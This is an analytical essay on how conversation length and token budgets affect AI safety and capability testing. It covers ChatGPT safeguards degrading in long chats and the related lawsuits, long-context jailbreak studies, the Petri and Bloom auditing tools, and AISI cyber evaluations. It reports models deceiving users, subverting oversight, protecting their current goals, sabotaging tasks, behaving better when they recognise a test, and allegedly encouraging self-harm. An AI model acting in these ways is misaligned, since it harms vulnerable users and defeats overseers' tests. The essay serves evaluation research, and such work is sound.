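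By the end of March, sessions could again be longer than 15 turns. In the meantime, Microsoft had introduced a choice of tones and, according to gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns*, a tagging system that helped the model tell the user's words, search results and its own replies apart. When the cap rose to ten, Microsoft executive Yusuf Mehdi wrote that the engineers' progress gave the company confidence "to expand the testing". LibFuzzer also raises its length limit gradually, but the public supplied Bing's inputs. The gradual increase at least let Microsoft watch each new range before allowing the next. If it had kept the cap at five, it would have stopped learning from its users how the model behaved in longer sessions, just as dav1d's developers stopped getting reports about large frames.

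### ChatGPT and months of use

OpenAI trained ChatGPT not to give instructions for self-harm and to direct people who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) says that these safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its rules.

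An OpenAI spokesperson repeated this to Gizmodo, in *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls 'Degrade,' As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*. Matt and Maria Raine brought the lawsuit, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged their 16-year-old son Adam to take his own life. OpenAI denies responsibility and has attributed any harm to Adam's "misuse" of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. Four more wrongful-death suits followed in November 2025. The plaintiffs' lawyers said their clients first used ChatGPT for things like schoolwork, recipes and spiritual guidance.

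Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits on 16 October 2026. In one, reported in LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), the parents say their son used ChatGPT only occasionally for nearly three years, mostly for homework and hobbies. They allege that from January 2026 it reinforced troubling ideas about life and death over three months of conversations about philosophy. He died in April. Another family sued on 27 October over medical advice that ChatGPT allegedly gave their daughter over about 25 days. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* notes that the allegations are unproven and that OpenAI removed the model involved, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT in February 2026. Eight states have also sued over alleged harm to users, including teenagers, according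 to Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026), which cites Reuters.

Someone can use ChatGPT every day for three months without having a long conversation, if they start a new, short chat each time. OpenAI's admission was about what happens within a conversation, so even a model that stayed reliable through 500 messages in one chat might fail someone whose state worsened over 50 short chats.

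### What OpenAI changed

Shortly before the August statement, OpenAI had begun suggesting breaks during long sessions, as eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces Mental Health Safeguards for ChatGPT* reported, but it did not cap conversations. Users can carry on, and Platformer points out that such messages are easy to ignore. But a hard cap might cut someone off in the middle of a crisis, a risk it didn't pose in a search engine.

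On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced parental controls in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* and said it would soon pass some sensitive conversations to models that reason for longer before answering. On 3 October, it updated ChatGPT's default model after working with more than 170 mental health experts.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes a safeguard that works across chats. When a conversation contains signs of serious risk, a separate model writes a short factual note, called a safety summary, which ChatGPT can take into account in later conversations for a limited time. Microsoft's remedy, clearing the context, is nearly the opposite. It may help a confused model, but it also removes the earlier messages that make an innocent-looking request worrying.

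### OpenAI's measurements

OpenAI gave its first figure for long conversations on 27 October 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. It built a set of long conversations from real-world scenarios, chosen because the model was likely to fail on them, and estimated that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability". The post doesn't give the number of conversations, their length, or who or what graded them. It also doesn't specify whether 95% is a share of replies or of whole conversations.

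The same post gives more detail about tests that weren't limited to long conversations. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, automated graders scored the updated model at 91%, compared with 77% for the August version. In a sample of 630, clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers from the updated model than from GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, so the scores depend partly on whose judgement the graders follow.

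OpenAI builds such sets because the conversations are rare. It estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, so a random sample of 10,000 messages would include about five. But as OpenAI points out, scores on hard cases don't measure how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use.

The earlier tests omitted some mental health risks as well as long conversations. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduces one test for replies to people who show signs of psychosis, mania or delusions, and another for unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. The August model scored 27% on the first and 51% on the second. OpenAI had released that model before either test existed.

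OpenAI has also changed how it tests long conversations. Its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) says the offline tests were typically very long conversations in which the earlier turns contained bad replies from past models. The new model wrote only the final reply, which OpenAI graded. This is a demanding test of whether a model can recover from a bad start, but it can't show whether the model would have got into that position by itself.

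By May 2026, OpenAI was also using a simulated user who reacts to what the model writes, so the conversation can go wrong gradually. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) gives the share of the model's messages that complied with policy:

| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 81.8% | 97.6% | 84.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 100% | 99.2% | 97.6% |
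| GPT-5.3 Instant | 100% | 99.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 99.9% | 96.3% | 91.3% |

OpenAI considers the last two models largely comparable, but both scored lower on self-harm than the older GPT-5.2 Instant.

An average over messages is an odd way to measure a problem that supposedly grows with length. If every conversation had 20 replies and each reply failed independently, a score of 91.3% would mean that only 16% of conversations were free of violations. If all the violations came from a few conversations in which every reply broke the rules, 91% of conversations could be free of them. The average also doesn't show where in a conversation the violations occur. A model that behaved perfectly for 18 replies and broke the rules in the last two would score 90%, the same as one whose two failures came at random points. A separate score for each position in the conversation would distinguish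 these cases.

In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi objects that OpenAI's mental health tests measure only whether a reply broke the company's policy, when what matters is whether the reply helped or harmed the user.

OpenAI reported that with its May 2026 safety update, safe responses in long single conversations improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases where the user might harm others. Another reason these figures are hard to interpret is that OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates. An improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

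In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) estimated failures in ordinary use by having the new model rewrite the last reply in real conversations with the previous one. The forecast rate of disallowed mental health replies fell from about 0.03% to 0.02%. Because the previous model had written the earlier replies, this method would miss any tendency of the new model to build on its own mistakes. The simulated-user tests can catch that. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, released in September, did better on them than GPT-5.6 Sol in all three categories.

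### Why a model might get worse as a conversation grows

During a chat, a model reads a changing conversation before each reply, but its parameters stay the same, so its training can't literally wear off.

Long conversations may cause failures because earlier instructions lose influence. Developers usually put their instructions at the start. If these take up 1,000 tokens and each turn adds 500, they make up two-thirds of the text after one turn and about 4% after 50. A model can still give them a lot of weight, so their share of the text is only suggestive. Microsoft first gave a related explanation for Bing's behaviour, saying that in very long sessions the model could lose track of which question it was answering. gHacks took the rise in the turn limit to eight as a sign that the tagging system was working, which would fit this explanation, but Microsoft was making other changes at the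 same time.

Microsoft's other explanation was that the model sometimes copied the tone of the questions. Language models learn by predicting how a text continues, and a hostile exchange usually continues with more hostility. If this explanation is right, the content of a conversation matters more than its length, and five insults might do more harm than twenty polite questions. Microsoft's remark that the bad replies took a lot of prompting is consistent with this, although the company published no test of either explanation.

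Errors may also make further errors more likely, because the model reads its earlier bad replies before writing the next one. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1% of replies until it first does so, and in 20% of replies after that. Its fifth reply would break the rule 1.7% of the time and its fiftieth 8.4%, even though the conversation's length has no effect by itself. OpenAI puts past models' bad replies into its tests, which suggests that it expects them to make the next reply harder to get right. To measure the effect, it would have to run the same conversations with good replies in place of the bad ones and compare the results.

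Long conversations would contain more failures than short ones even if the model did not become more likely to fail as they went on. A model that fails in 1% of its replies, regardless of what came before, has about a 5% chance of failing at least once in five replies and a 39% chance in 50. A single failure late in a long chat is therefore not enough to show that the model had become more likely to fail.

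### Length, topic and user

People who hold long conversations with a chatbot also differ from those who ask it one question. Suppose 1% of short conversations and 20% of long ones involve someone in distress. If the model fails in 2% of those conversations, regardless of length, and in no others, it will fail in 0.02% of short conversations and 0.4% of long ones, a 20-fold difference even though length has no effect.

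A conversation may also become long because it is going badly. A journalist who gets a strange reply has a reason to keep going, and so does a lonely person who gets an affectionate one. We can't tell from these incidents whether length caused the failures or resulted from them, because journalists wrote about the sessions that went wrong and families sue when something terrible has happened. Neither group can tell us how many equally long conversations went well.

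OpenAI's best evidence that length matters is a comparison in the October 2025 post. In long conversations where the user asks for self-harm instructions, the updated model was safer than its predecessor, and its safety held up better as the conversation went on. The topic is fixed in this comparison, unlike in the incidents. But a user who asks for the same thing over many turns also applies more pressure, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of length from that of persistence.

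A tester could separate the effect of length from that of distress or provocation by making the same request after five harmless turns, after 50 harmless turns, and after 50 turns of distress or provocation. Controlled tests of context length and automated auditors such as Petri make these comparisons more practical. The results affect which safeguard makes sense. If 50 turns about recipes are enough to weaken a model, a turn cap addresses the cause. If only distress or provocation weakens it, a cap would interrupt many harmless conversations and still let the model fail in short ones.

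## Petri, Bloom and long-context tests: checking a model's conduct as length grows

Researchers have done part of this comparison by placing the same request next to different amounts of text and checking whether the model still refuses it. Others have one AI model hold a whole conversation with another, which is closer to real use but makes it harder to tell whether length caused a failure. There was already reason to distrust short tests, because Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found in 2024 that harmful answers rose predictably with the number of examples in a prompt.

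### The same request with a document attached

*LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on 1,543 requests, each paired with web text averaging 5,424 words. Paid workers searched for documents on subjects such as fraud and self-harm, then wrote instructions likely to draw an unsafe reply, such as a request to summarise ways of obtaining personal information for illegal use. The team gave each model the instruction before the text, after the text and on its own.

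Every model scored worse with documents. OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 73.7% safe to 40.4%, and Meta's much smaller Llama 3.1 8B fell from 74.2% to 13.4%. These two models would have seemed about equally safe in a test without documents. Claude 3.5 Haiku fell least, from 89.9% to 77.7%.

Some of the fall comes from the scoring. A case with a document counts as safe only if the replies in both positions are safe, while a case without one needs only one safe reply. Mixtral 8x7B was safe in 44.7% of cases without documents. If its two replies with a document were independent and each had the same 44.7% chance of being safe, both would be safe in 20.0% of cases. Its actual score was 20.1%, so the documents may have had no effect on how safe its replies were.

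The scoring alone can't explain GPT-4o's result. If GPT-4o had been safe 73.7% of the time in each position, both replies would have been safe in at least 47.4% of cases, even if its failures in the two positions never coincided. By the same calculation, ten of the 16 models fell further than the scoring could explain.

Lu and colleagues ran 400 of the cases on four models, using different texts of equal length, to find out whether length or subject mattered. All four models were least safe with the original, relevant text. Random words had about the same effect as documents on other subjects. A relevant document also makes the task easier, because the model can take harmful material from it instead of supplying its own.

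The team then took 200 cases with more than 8,000 words of text, cut the text into 100-word paragraphs and built shorter versions from the most relevant ones. Two Llama 3.1 models became steadily less safe as the text grew. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less safe with the first 500 words and then hardly changed. A test limited to 500 words would have revealed most of the problem in the GPT-4o models, but not in the Llama models.

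### Refusals that rise or fall with length

*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested agents with up to 200,000 tokens of added text, or padding, and in one case 800,000. The agents attempted harmless tasks as well as 44 harmful ones from AgentHarm, a test set for agents that use simulated tools, such as a search engine. The researchers chose the easiest version of each task, with step-by-step instructions, so that the agents could complete it without padding.

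These are the results when random tokens followed the task, comparing no padding with 200,000 tokens unless the table gives another length:

| Model | Refusals of harmful tasks | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | rose from about 5% to nearly 40% | fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | fell from about 80% to 10–40% | fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | fell slightly up to 50,000 tokens, then jumped | fell by 10 percentage points |
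| GPT-5 | stayed very high | stable up to 10,000 tokens, not tested further |

The figure for Grok 4 Fast is a range because the paper's abstract gives about 10%, while its results section gives half the original 80%.

Results on harmless tasks make it doubtful that GPT-4.1-nano became safer with length and Grok 4 Fast more dangerous, as their refusal rates alone suggest. With 200,000 tokens of padding, Grok refused fewer harmful tasks but could not complete even harmless ones, so its extra attempts would have done little damage. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmful tasks fell to a third, but its score on harmless tasks halved, so much of the apparent gain in safety was probably a loss of ability. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training caused some of the extra refusals.

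Suppose an agent refuses 20 of 100 harmful tasks at every prompt length. With a short prompt it completes 90% of the other 80, or 72 tasks. With a long prompt it completes only 45%, or 36 tasks. Someone counting only completed tasks would conclude that length had halved the danger, although the agent was just as willing as before. A later model that refused no more often, but handled long prompts as well as this agent handles short ones, would complete all 72. Testers can detect the loss of ability by running harmless tasks at the same lengths.

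GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast also lost ability more slowly when the padding came before the task than when it came after. The researchers suggest that putting the padding first keeps the instructions close to the point where the agent acts on them. Padding before the task resembles a new request after a long history, while padding after it resembles a user who sets a task and then adds a lot of information. A tester who used only one position could misjudge the size of the effect in the other.

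The two studies differ on whether random text is a good substitute for ordinary text. In LongSafety, the choice between them made little difference to safety. In the other study, GPT-4.1-nano scored lower on the harmful tasks when its context contained random tokens than when it contained fiction or encyclopaedia articles, and lower still when it contained descriptions of other tasks. Random tokens are easy to produce at any length, but they may exaggerate how much ability an agent would lose over a long stretch of ordinary work.

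The researchers stopped testing GPT-5 on harmless tasks at 10,000 tokens because the results had been stable and the runs were expensive. But Grok's ability fell most sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, so GPT-5's stable results up to 10,000 tokens are weak evidence of how it would perform at 200,000.

In both studies, the request is short and surrounded by long text. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) instead breaks the harmful request into fragments, scatters them through up to 64,000 tokens and ends with a neutral question that the model can answer only by combining them. It tests 15 frontier models and compares the results with those for the same request stated openly. Ability is particularly important here, because a model that fails to connect the fragments will look as safe as one that connects them and refuses.

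### How Petri runs a conversation

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced an open-source tool that replaces the padding with a live conversation between two models. The auditor model plays the user and simulates everything else that the target, the model under test, encounters. Unlike padding, the auditor can react to what the target writes, so it can imitate a user who keeps pressing after a refusal.

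A researcher starts by writing a seed instruction, usually a paragraph describing a situation and what to look for. In one of Anthropic's examples, the auditor poses as a partner in a wealth management firm who asks for investment recommendations. The client files reveal that the target will be instructed from tomorrow to favour high-risk investments, which earn the firm more in fees. This tests whether the target tries to protect its current goals.

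The auditor writes the target's system prompt (its standing instructions), invents suitable tools and sends the first message. When the target uses a tool, the auditor makes up the result. It then reads the conversation so far and chooses whether to continue, end the conversation, or roll it back to an earlier point and try something else. Afterwards a third model, the judge, reads the record and scores it from 1 to 10 on dozens of qualities, such as deception of the user. Researchers use the scores to decide which records to read themselves.

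When Anthropic launched Petri, it tested 14 target models with 111 seed instructions. Five models each served as auditor for every seed, producing 555 conversations per target. The same five models judged every conversation, producing 2,775 scores per target. Anthropic found deception, attempts to subvert oversight and cooperation with misuse. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds and used two auditors and three judges, producing 362 conversations and 1,086 scores per target.

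### What a limit of 30 turns allows

Petri's default limit is 30 auditor turns per scenario, according to Meridian Labs' *Running Audits*, part of the manual for the current version. Examples in two tutorials for the original version set the limit at 12 turns (*First audit*) and 40 turns (*Running Petri Eval*). Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it can set any limit, so the default doesn't establish how long those conversations were.

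A 30-turn limit would cover the 15 questions at which Bing Chat became unreliable, but rollbacks may keep the longest conversation shorter than that limit. If the auditor uses 20 turns, rolls the conversation back to turn 5 and continues for ten more, it has used all 30 turns, but the two versions of the conversation are only 20 and 15 turns long. Anthropic rewrote the auditor's instructions to encourage earlier rollbacks because early auditors tended to repeat a refused request or apply more pressure, which usually led to more refusals. Rolling back early is a sensible way to find an approach that works, but it uses up turns that could have tested length. Anyone testing length should turn rollbacks off, or at least report the longest unbroken conversation.

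### Bloom: measuring one behaviour

Petri explores many kinds of behaviour, whereas Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, present a tool for measuring how often a single behaviour occurs. A researcher describes the behaviour in a configuration file and can add example conversations. Bloom then works in four stages:

1. A model expands the description into a detailed account of the behaviour and how it might arise.
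2. A model writes scenarios intended to produce it, each with a user, a system prompt and a setting.
3. An auditor plays out every scenario, simulating the user and any tools, until the behaviour appears or the turn limit runs out.
4. A judge scores each conversation, and a second judge writes a report on the whole set.

For the first results, Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models for four behaviours, including sabotage during long tasks and encouragement of a user's delusions. They ran three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour, or 19,200 in total. Their main measure is the share of conversations that scored at least 7 out of 10 for the behaviour.

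To check Bloom, the researchers gave models hidden instructions to behave oddly in ten different ways. For nine of the ten, Bloom's scores clearly separated the altered model from the original. The exception was self-promotion, which the original model showed about as often. This is good evidence that Bloom can detect behaviour that appears within its limit. They also note that conversation length can affect how much the scores vary between repeated sets.

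Meridian Labs' *Evaluation* gives a default of 15 turns for a later version of Bloom that runs on Petri, and includes an example that compares limits of 15 and 30. This comparison has to account for the fact that a longer conversation gives the model more chances to fail. If the behaviour appears in 10% of conversations by turn 15, a constant risk per turn would raise this to 19% by turn 30. Only a figure above 19% would be a clear sign that later turns are riskier, though a lower figure wouldn't rule this out, because the scenarios most likely to produce the behaviour may already have done so by turn 15.

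Because Bloom stops when the behaviour appears, testers can also record the turn at which each conversation ended. If the number of conversations that have shown the behaviour is still rising steadily when the turns run out, the limit is probably too low. If the number has levelled off, that is more reassuring but not conclusive, since the mutant-catching rate for the answer-set program levelled off twice before rising again.

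### What long conversations cost

Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes running the full default set of more than 170 scenarios as "typically a few hours and a non-trivial API spend". The cost grows faster than the number of turns, as in any conversation with a language model, because each turn requires processing the history again. Here two models process it instead of one.

Suppose each turn adds 1,000 tokens. A 30-turn record then has 30,000, in line with Anthropic's remark that transcripts often run to tens of thousands. On the first turn each model reads 1,000 tokens, on the second 2,000, and so on. Over T turns, each reads 1,000 × T(T + 1)/2 tokens. The judge reads the finished record once. Leaving out rollbacks and the auditor's private reasoning, this gives:

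| Turns | Auditor and target | Judge | All 170 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 240,000 tokens | 15,000 tokens | 43 million tokens |
| 30 | 930,000 | 30,000 | 163 million |
| 60 | 3.66 million | 60,000 | 632 million |
| 120 | 14.52 million | 120,000 | 2.5 billion |

Doubling the number of turns in a conversation roughly quadruples its cost. A budget that covers 170 conversations of 30 turns each would cover only 11 conversations of 120 turns each. If none of those 11 went wrong, the failure rate for conversations of that length could still be as high as 24%, even if the 11 were a random sample. Adding ten 120-turn conversations to the original 170, instead of lengthening every conversation, would increase the cost by about 90%.

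If a provider cached intermediate results and charged a tenth of the normal price for text a model had already processed, going from 30 turns to 120 would multiply the reading cost by about 11 instead of 16. By default, Petri also uses context compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the auditor's history with a summary when the history gets too long. This limits how much the auditor reads per turn, so its reading cost eventually grows in proportion to the number of turns. Meridian Labs notes that compaction loses some detail. If the summary leaves out a fact that the auditor invented on turn 10, the auditor may contradict it on turn 70.

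Testers can use fewer tokens by starting from a finished history, as OpenAI did when it filled the earlier turns with older models' bad replies. Reading a 120-turn history once takes 120,000 tokens. If the history were built turn by turn, the target would read 7.26 million tokens in total, and so would the auditor. A tester can also attach the same final request to the first five, 30 and 120 turns of one history. This keeps the request fixed, as in the padding studies, but the text before it reads like a conversation. If the history comes from a real user, it won't contain the auditor's mannerisms. As in OpenAI's tests, though, the tester doesn't learn how the target would have steered the conversation itself.

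### Auditors that give the test away

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, and long automated conversations give it more opportunities to recognise one. If each message from the auditor had an independent 2% chance of containing a clue that the conversation was a test, 18% of conversations would contain at least one clue after ten messages, 45% after 30 and 87% after 100. The model might then seem to become safer as the conversation grew only because it was more likely to notice the test, which would hide some of the decline in conduct that testers are looking for.

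Clues that a conversation is simulated are often easy to find. Anthropic found that the auditor's messages contained 5.8 times as many questions as real users' messages and used the word "curious" 233 times as often. Some simulated messages carried dates in 2024, before the end of the target's training data, so the target could infer that they weren't live. Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as auditor, also confused itself with the target in about 10% of conversations.

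In Petri 2.0, Anthropic added a classifier that checks each auditor message before the target sees it and sends back any that seem implausible for rewriting. Anthropic also added background detail to the seeds, so the auditor had less to invent. Across the Claude models, the classifier alone reduced signs that the target had recognised a test by a median of 37.2%, the new seeds alone by 21.7%, and both together by 47.3%. These figures count only cases in which the target stated its suspicion, so they don't measure how often it recognised a test without saying so. In the current version of Petri, the classifier is off by default.

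Making the scenarios more realistic also made some of them harder to complete. The obvious opportunities for bad behaviour now came later in the conversation, surrounded by routine material, and some targets missed them. Several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, which looked like an improvement when judged by the scores alone. Anthropic found the likely reason, the missed opportunities, by reading the records. Realistic scenarios may therefore need a higher turn limit. If a tester cuts the limit from 30 to 15 to save money, and the opportunity comes on turn 20, the target will pass without reaching it.

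Some newer remedies use real material. Anthropic has given the auditor system prompts, tool definitions and codebases from actual use, so that it doesn't have to invent them. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Petri 3.0 Adds Realism, Adaptability to AI Model Evaluations* describes an add-on called Dish that imitates real deployment conditions. These remedies should help most with coding agents, whose environment is mostly files and tools. They help less with a conversation about someone's private life, where the simulated user writes most of what the target reads.

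Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* recommends checking the scores for auditor failure and for getting stuck in loops, then dropping or repeating the affected runs. That is reasonable when the auditor is at fault. But if long conversations break down more often, dropping the affected runs removes more of the evidence at longer lengths and leaves only the long conversations that went smoothly. Reporting how many runs were dropped at each length would help readers judge how much this matters.

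### Judges that read the whole record

A judge may have to find one bad reply in a record of tens of thousands of tokens. It also reads every branch that the auditor abandoned, so its context window has to hold more than the longest conversation. Anthropic found that judges sometimes invented details. Asking the judge to quote the important passages before scoring made this much less common, but this method still depends on the judge noticing those passages.

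Lu and colleagues used a different method for LongSafety. One model summarised the document, another listed the risks in the request, and a third used both to grade the reply. On 500 test cases this was 92% accurate, compared with 89.6% without the summary. This method worked because the long document was background and the reply was short. In a long conversation, any reply may be the harmful one, and a summary could leave it out.

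Judges agree fairly well with people on the records checked so far. In the Bloom study, the best judge's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with human scores, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. But the study compared them on only 40 records, covering 12 behaviours, which is too few to tell whether the judge does worse on long records. Testers could find out by adapting mutation testing. They would insert the same bad reply at the beginning, middle and end of harmless records of 10, 30 and 120 turns, and count how often the judge finds it. If it finds 95% in the short records and 60% in the long ones, a lower measured rate of bad behaviour in long conversations may only mean that the judge misses more of it.

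## The UK AI Security Institute: cyber capabilities that appear only at large token budgets

Capability evaluations test what a model is able to do, such as break into a computer network, whereas Petri and Bloom test how it tends to behave. Failing a capability evaluation suggests that a model is less dangerous, so a token budget that is too small makes the model look safer than it is. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published several studies of this problem in 2026.

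### How a token budget ends a run

An agent works in a loop. The model reads the history of the run and writes a command, and the harness carries it out and adds the output to the history. The harness also counts tokens and stops the run when the count reaches the budget. A task that is unfinished at that point counts as a failure.

As in Petri's conversations, most of the tokens go to rereading the history. If each step adds 1,000 tokens and every token the model reads counts towards the limit, a budget of 2.5 million tokens runs out after 70 steps, when the history is only 70,000 tokens long. A budget of 50 million allows about 770 steps if the harness compacts the context whenever the history reaches 130,000 tokens.

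Evaluators also differ in how they count tokens. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gives agents 5 million tokens and 10 hours per run, but text the model has already processed counts only a tenth as much as new input. The budget would therefore last for roughly three times as many steps as it would if every token counted in full.

An agent can fail a test because it can't do the task or because it needs more tokens. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives an example of the second. Six tasks in AISI's main cyber suite would take a human expert eight hours or more. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt but not the sixth. Without the cap, it solved the sixth on every attempt too.

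A run that hits its token limit might still have failed with more tokens. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a joint exercise by national AI institutes, tested models on Cybench, a public set of cyber tasks. One model reached the token limit in about 81% of its failures, yet a much larger budget barely improved its success rate. Testers can see from the record that a run hit its limit, but they have to try a larger budget to learn whether the limit caused the failure.

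### Fifty million tokens per attempt

Until late 2025, larger token budgets rarely helped agents in cyber tests. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models tended to lose track of their progress and failed to recover from mistakes, so extra tokens mostly added cost. AISI and the security company Irregular checked whether this was still true of models released up to November 2025.

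Each organisation used a selection of its private cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 agent turns. Both used some form of context compaction. All the models did better with more budget, but the newer ones gained more. The recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the budget that evaluators usually allow.

The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded that the models couldn't solve them.

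AISI warns that these results cover only cyber tasks and that the samples were too small to give precise success rates. It also couldn't fully separate the models' contribution from that of the software that runs them as agents. When models ran in the same type of software, some used the extra tokens much better than others, which suggests that the model matters.

The average AISI run cost around $10, and none cost as much as $60. Irregular's runs cost from under $1 for easy tasks to nearly $100 for a few hard ones. These sums add up because an evaluation needs many runs. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues) describes a full evaluation with five runs on each of 107 tasks, which at $10 a run would cost $5,350 per model. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one public leaderboard spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent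 runs, or $1.84 each. At AISI's average, that many runs would cost about $217,300.

### Larger budgets outside cybersecurity

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, extended the work to other subjects. They tested six models, three successive generations each from Anthropic and OpenAI, on five benchmarks. They also used AISI's earlier results from two sets of cyber tasks, for a total of 12 models and seven benchmarks.

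Each model attempted each task five times under each of two conditions. In both, it could submit up to 999 answers. In one condition, the harness confirmed only that it had saved the answer. In the other, the harness also reported whether the answer was correct (or how many points it had earned) and ended the run once an answer was fully correct. To avoid wasting tokens, the harness also ended a run if another model judged that at least three answers in a row meant the same thing.

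The researchers compared the success rate at the budget that earlier evaluations typically used with the rate at a much larger one:

| Benchmark | Typical budget | Larger budget | Average gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 tokens | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
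| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The software benchmarks gained little partly because their usual budgets are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later post on the same research, reports a gain of about 25% on software tasks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The table gives much smaller gains because it starts from the top of each typical range. TerminalBench's range runs from 932,000 to 7.3 million tokens. Its leaderboard limits time instead of tokens, allowing 10 minutes to 3.3 hours depending on the task, so the researchers had to estimate how many tokens the agents would use in that time.

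The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems. Each problem counts for 8.3 percentage points, so the average gain is about 1.4 problems. Some of these public problems may also have been in newer models' training data.

The scoring was generous because a task counted as solved if any submission was correct, even when the model had no way of knowing which one. A larger budget could therefore raise a score but never lower it. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models found a good answer and then moved away from it. The rule seems fairer for cyber tasks, because an agent can often tell whether it has got into a system.

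In another respect, the results are probably too low, because the researchers used one simple agent program for everything. A program designed for a particular benchmark might score higher with the same number of tokens.

### What each further gain costs

In the study with Irregular, AISI's success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, which means that each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Suppose a model solves 40% of tasks with 2.5 million tokens per run, and each doubling adds five points:

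| Budget per run | Success rate | Extra tokens for the last five points |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 40% | |
| 5 million | 45% | 2.5 million |
| 10 million | 50% | 5 million |
| 20 million | 55% | 10 million |
| 40 million | 60% | 20 million |
| 80 million | 65% | 40 million |

Raising the success rate from 60% to 65% takes 16 times as many tokens as raising it from 40% to 45%. If the pattern continued, reaching 100% would take seven more doublings of the token budget, to about 10 billion tokens per run. Actual token use would be somewhat lower, since a run can stop when it succeeds.

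An evaluator on a fixed budget has good reason to stop early on such a curve, but can miss gains that matter. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model whose success rate rises from 5% with 2 million tokens to 30% with 50 million, an increase that could change a risk assessment.

The smooth curve comes from averaging over many tasks. Jorgensen and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for any one task varies within a fairly narrow range on a logarithmic scale. A task therefore tends to go from almost never solved to usually solved over a few doublings of the budget. If five tasks out of 100 become solvable between 2.5 million and 5 million tokens, another five between 5 million and 10 million, and so on, the average success rate rises by five percentage points per doubling, although the rate for each of those tasks rises much more steeply.

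Many short runs are a poor substitute for one long run. If a task takes about 20 million tokens, ten runs of 2 million tokens each will probably all fail, even though they also use 20 million tokens in total.

The curve therefore depends on the choice of tasks as well as on the model. If no task in a suite needs more than 10 million tokens, scores will level off at that budget, even if the model could solve harder tasks with more tokens.

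### Longer tasks need more tokens

AISI compared the number of tokens agents needed to complete a task with the time a skilled person would take. It used 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. For each task, it took the successful run that used the fewest tokens, whichever agent produced it. The number of tokens grew in proportion to human time raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens.

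AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task. These are hard to reconcile with the exponent. A 40-hour week is 2,400 minutes, so even with an exponent of 1.0, a week-long task should need 2,400 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, which would be millions or tens of millions rather than billions. AISI described the full analysis as forthcoming.

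The true exponent may be higher than the estimate because the comparison can include only tasks that some agent solved within its budget. If most long tasks need more tokens than the budget allows, the data leave them out, and long tasks appear to need fewer tokens than they do.

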